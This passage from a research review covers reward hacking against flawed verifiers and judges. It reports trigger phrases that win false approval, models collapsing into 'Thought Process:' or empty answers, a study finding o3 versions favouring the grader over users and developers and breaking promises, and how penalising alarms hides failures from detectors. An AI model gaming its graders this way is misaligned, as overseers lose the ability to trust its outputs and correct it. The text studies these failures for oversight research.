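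Whether accuracy stalls or collapses depends on what comes with the trigger. The model that learned to write "Certainly" mostly went on to do the arithmetic properly. The model that learned to write "python" produced something that looked like a program and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger t,

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) · Σ A*(y),

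where the sum runs over the set S_t of answers that contain the trigger. A*(y) measures how much better answer y is than the model's other answers to the same question, according to a perfect verifier. Common triggers with a negative C(t) led to collapse, and those with a positive C(t) tended to make accuracy stall. Rare triggers with a negative C(t) usually died out before the model could exploit them.

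The verifier's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. In one variation, the verifier accepted nearly right answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. It therefore accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than the verifier that allowed errors in both directions. Training still went worse, probably because the reward steadily pushed the model to one side.

Using a perfect verifier in every tenth training step mostly restored accuracy where it had stalled. Preventing a collapse required one in every second step, and in most cases the model kept producing the trigger alongside correct work.

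### Reconciling the results

Plesner and colleagues studied a different kind of verifier error from Egashira and colleagues, which may be why the two groups seem to disagree about how much such errors matter. Plesner and colleagues reversed verdicts at random, so the same answer might receive the correct verdict next time. They state that these controlled errors do not represent a verifier's persistent blind spots.

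Plesner and colleagues also trained their model with language models as verifiers, whose errors are not random. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.704, and the score then fell to 0.652 while the judge's marks went up. The model appears to have started exploiting its judge. However, they did only one run with each judge, and they caution that the curves don't identify a particular exploit.

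Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies, reconcile the findings in a similar way. They conclude that the structure of the errors determines the kind of harm, while their frequency determines how much occurs. Their review includes cases where nobody planted the flaw. One judge tended to accept answers that began like reasoning, and 94 per cent of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the model had learned to submit empty answers.

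Errors can also be persistent without being exploitable. If the answer key is wrong for some questions, a model can't use that error to earn rewards on other questions. In one study, wrong keys based on the model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points when they affected 10 per cent of questions and by 9.8 points when they affected all of them.

Whether a verifier's errors are mostly false alarms or missed failures depends partly on its type. Rules that compare an answer with a key err mostly by rejecting right answers, while language-model judges err mostly by accepting wrong ones. Moving from mathematics to work that only a judge can assess therefore tends to replace false alarms with missed failures, which are dangerous if the agent can learn to trigger them.

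The evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and tolerance to errors varies between families. In one study, a Qwen model still scored 72 per cent on a mathematics test after the rewards for 40 per cent of questions were reversed, compared with 76 per cent when it was trained without errors. A Llama model collapsed when the rewards for 30 per cent were reversed.

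### Why a useful flaw becomes harmful

A lenient overseer can help a detector by letting an agent's failures unfold. If the agent is fixed, each recorded failure gives the detector another example without making the next failure more likely. But if the agent also trains on the overseer's approval, every failure the overseer lets pass counts as a success, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat it.

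The invented phrase that fools a verifier has the same double effect. A fixed agent would keep using it in 1 per cent of its answers, and somebody who inspected the accepted answers could discover the flaw and add the ones with the phrase to the detector's training data as failures. An agent that trains on the verifier's verdicts might use the phrase in most of its answers before anybody inspected them.

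Training can lower a detector's recall even if the agent learns no new ways to evade it. Suppose a detector catches 90 of an agent's 100 failures, and the agent is then trained with a penalty for each alarm. The agent eliminates 85 of the failures that the detector caught but still makes the 10 that the detector missed. It now fails 15 times instead of 100, but the detector catches only 5 of those failures. Its recall has dropped from 90 per cent to 33 per cent, although the detector itself hasn't changed.

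Keeping the detector's scores out of the reward avoids this direct effect, but that may not be enough if the agent learns to seek the approval of graders in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this tendency in OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers took four versions from successive stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught copies of each version that the grader wanted one thing and users or developers wanted another, then observed which preference the copies followed.

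Later versions of the model sided more with the grader. Their choices between users and developers shifted much less, so this was not a general change in how the model responded to authority. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests, and results were mixed on the other two. In a separate test of honesty, a late version was much more likely to break a promise when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task.

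Højmark and colleagues think that training favours this tendency because a model that works out what the grader rewards scores well on almost any task. Training also cannot penalise the tendency while the grader rewards the intended behaviour, because a model that follows the grader then acts the same as one that follows its developers. Data collected under supervision may therefore give a failure detector no sign of what the agent would do if the grader rewarded something else. A teacher with better labels would not fix this, because the agent's behaviour under supervision is acceptable.

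### Failures that nobody can verify

Every comparison of detectors needs a record of which outputs really failed. Studies of weak overseers get this record by using problems with known answers, but as AI systems take on work beyond human ability, one may not exist.

A proof checker such as Lean can confirm a mathematical proof that no person could follow. But Gupta and Joshi point out that it confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem. An overseer still has to judge that, and many other kinds of work, such as research plans and security reviews, have no formal statement.

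Without a true record, developers would have to score detectors against the best available judge, and this can rank the detectors in the wrong order. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are failures, and the judge recognises only the 80 most obvious. One detector has learned to imitate the judge and flags exactly those 80, while another flags all 100. Measured against the judge's labels, the first detector gets a perfect F1-score of 1.00, and the second gets 0.89 because 20 of its correct flags count as false alarms. Measured against the truth, the first gets 0.89 and the second gets 1.00.

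Shared errors can reverse an AUROC ranking in this way, but random errors in the judge's labels would not, given enough data. Shared errors would also undermine any attempt to repeat the Catcher experiment on superhuman work, because the teacher whose detector agreed best with the judge would appear to be the better teacher.

Developers could instead test a detector on problems with known answers, but it may not work equally well on the rest. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector of shared errors whose AUROC dropped from 0.82 to about 0.65 on datasets that were missing from its training, and those datasets contained ordinary questions, not superhuman ones.

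Gorbett and colleagues also worked out how much anyone can learn about shared errors without true labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". An overseer that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and we can tell this without knowing which. If two overseers both accept both claims, they must share an error. If they do this on 6 of 100 pairs, they jointly accept a false claim on at least 6 per cent of pairs.

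Both overseers may be wrong about many more pairs of claims than their contradictions reveal. If both accept the false claim in a pair and reject the true one, their verdicts look the same as those of two overseers who are right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled verdicts cannot distinguish these cases without further assumptions, however many verdicts there are. In their experiments, contradictions revealed between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors in the models' answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. For probes trained on both claims in each pair, the range was 5 to 77 per cent. As an overseer learns to contradict itself less often, the number of errors that this method can prove approaches zero, even if the overseer still makes many.
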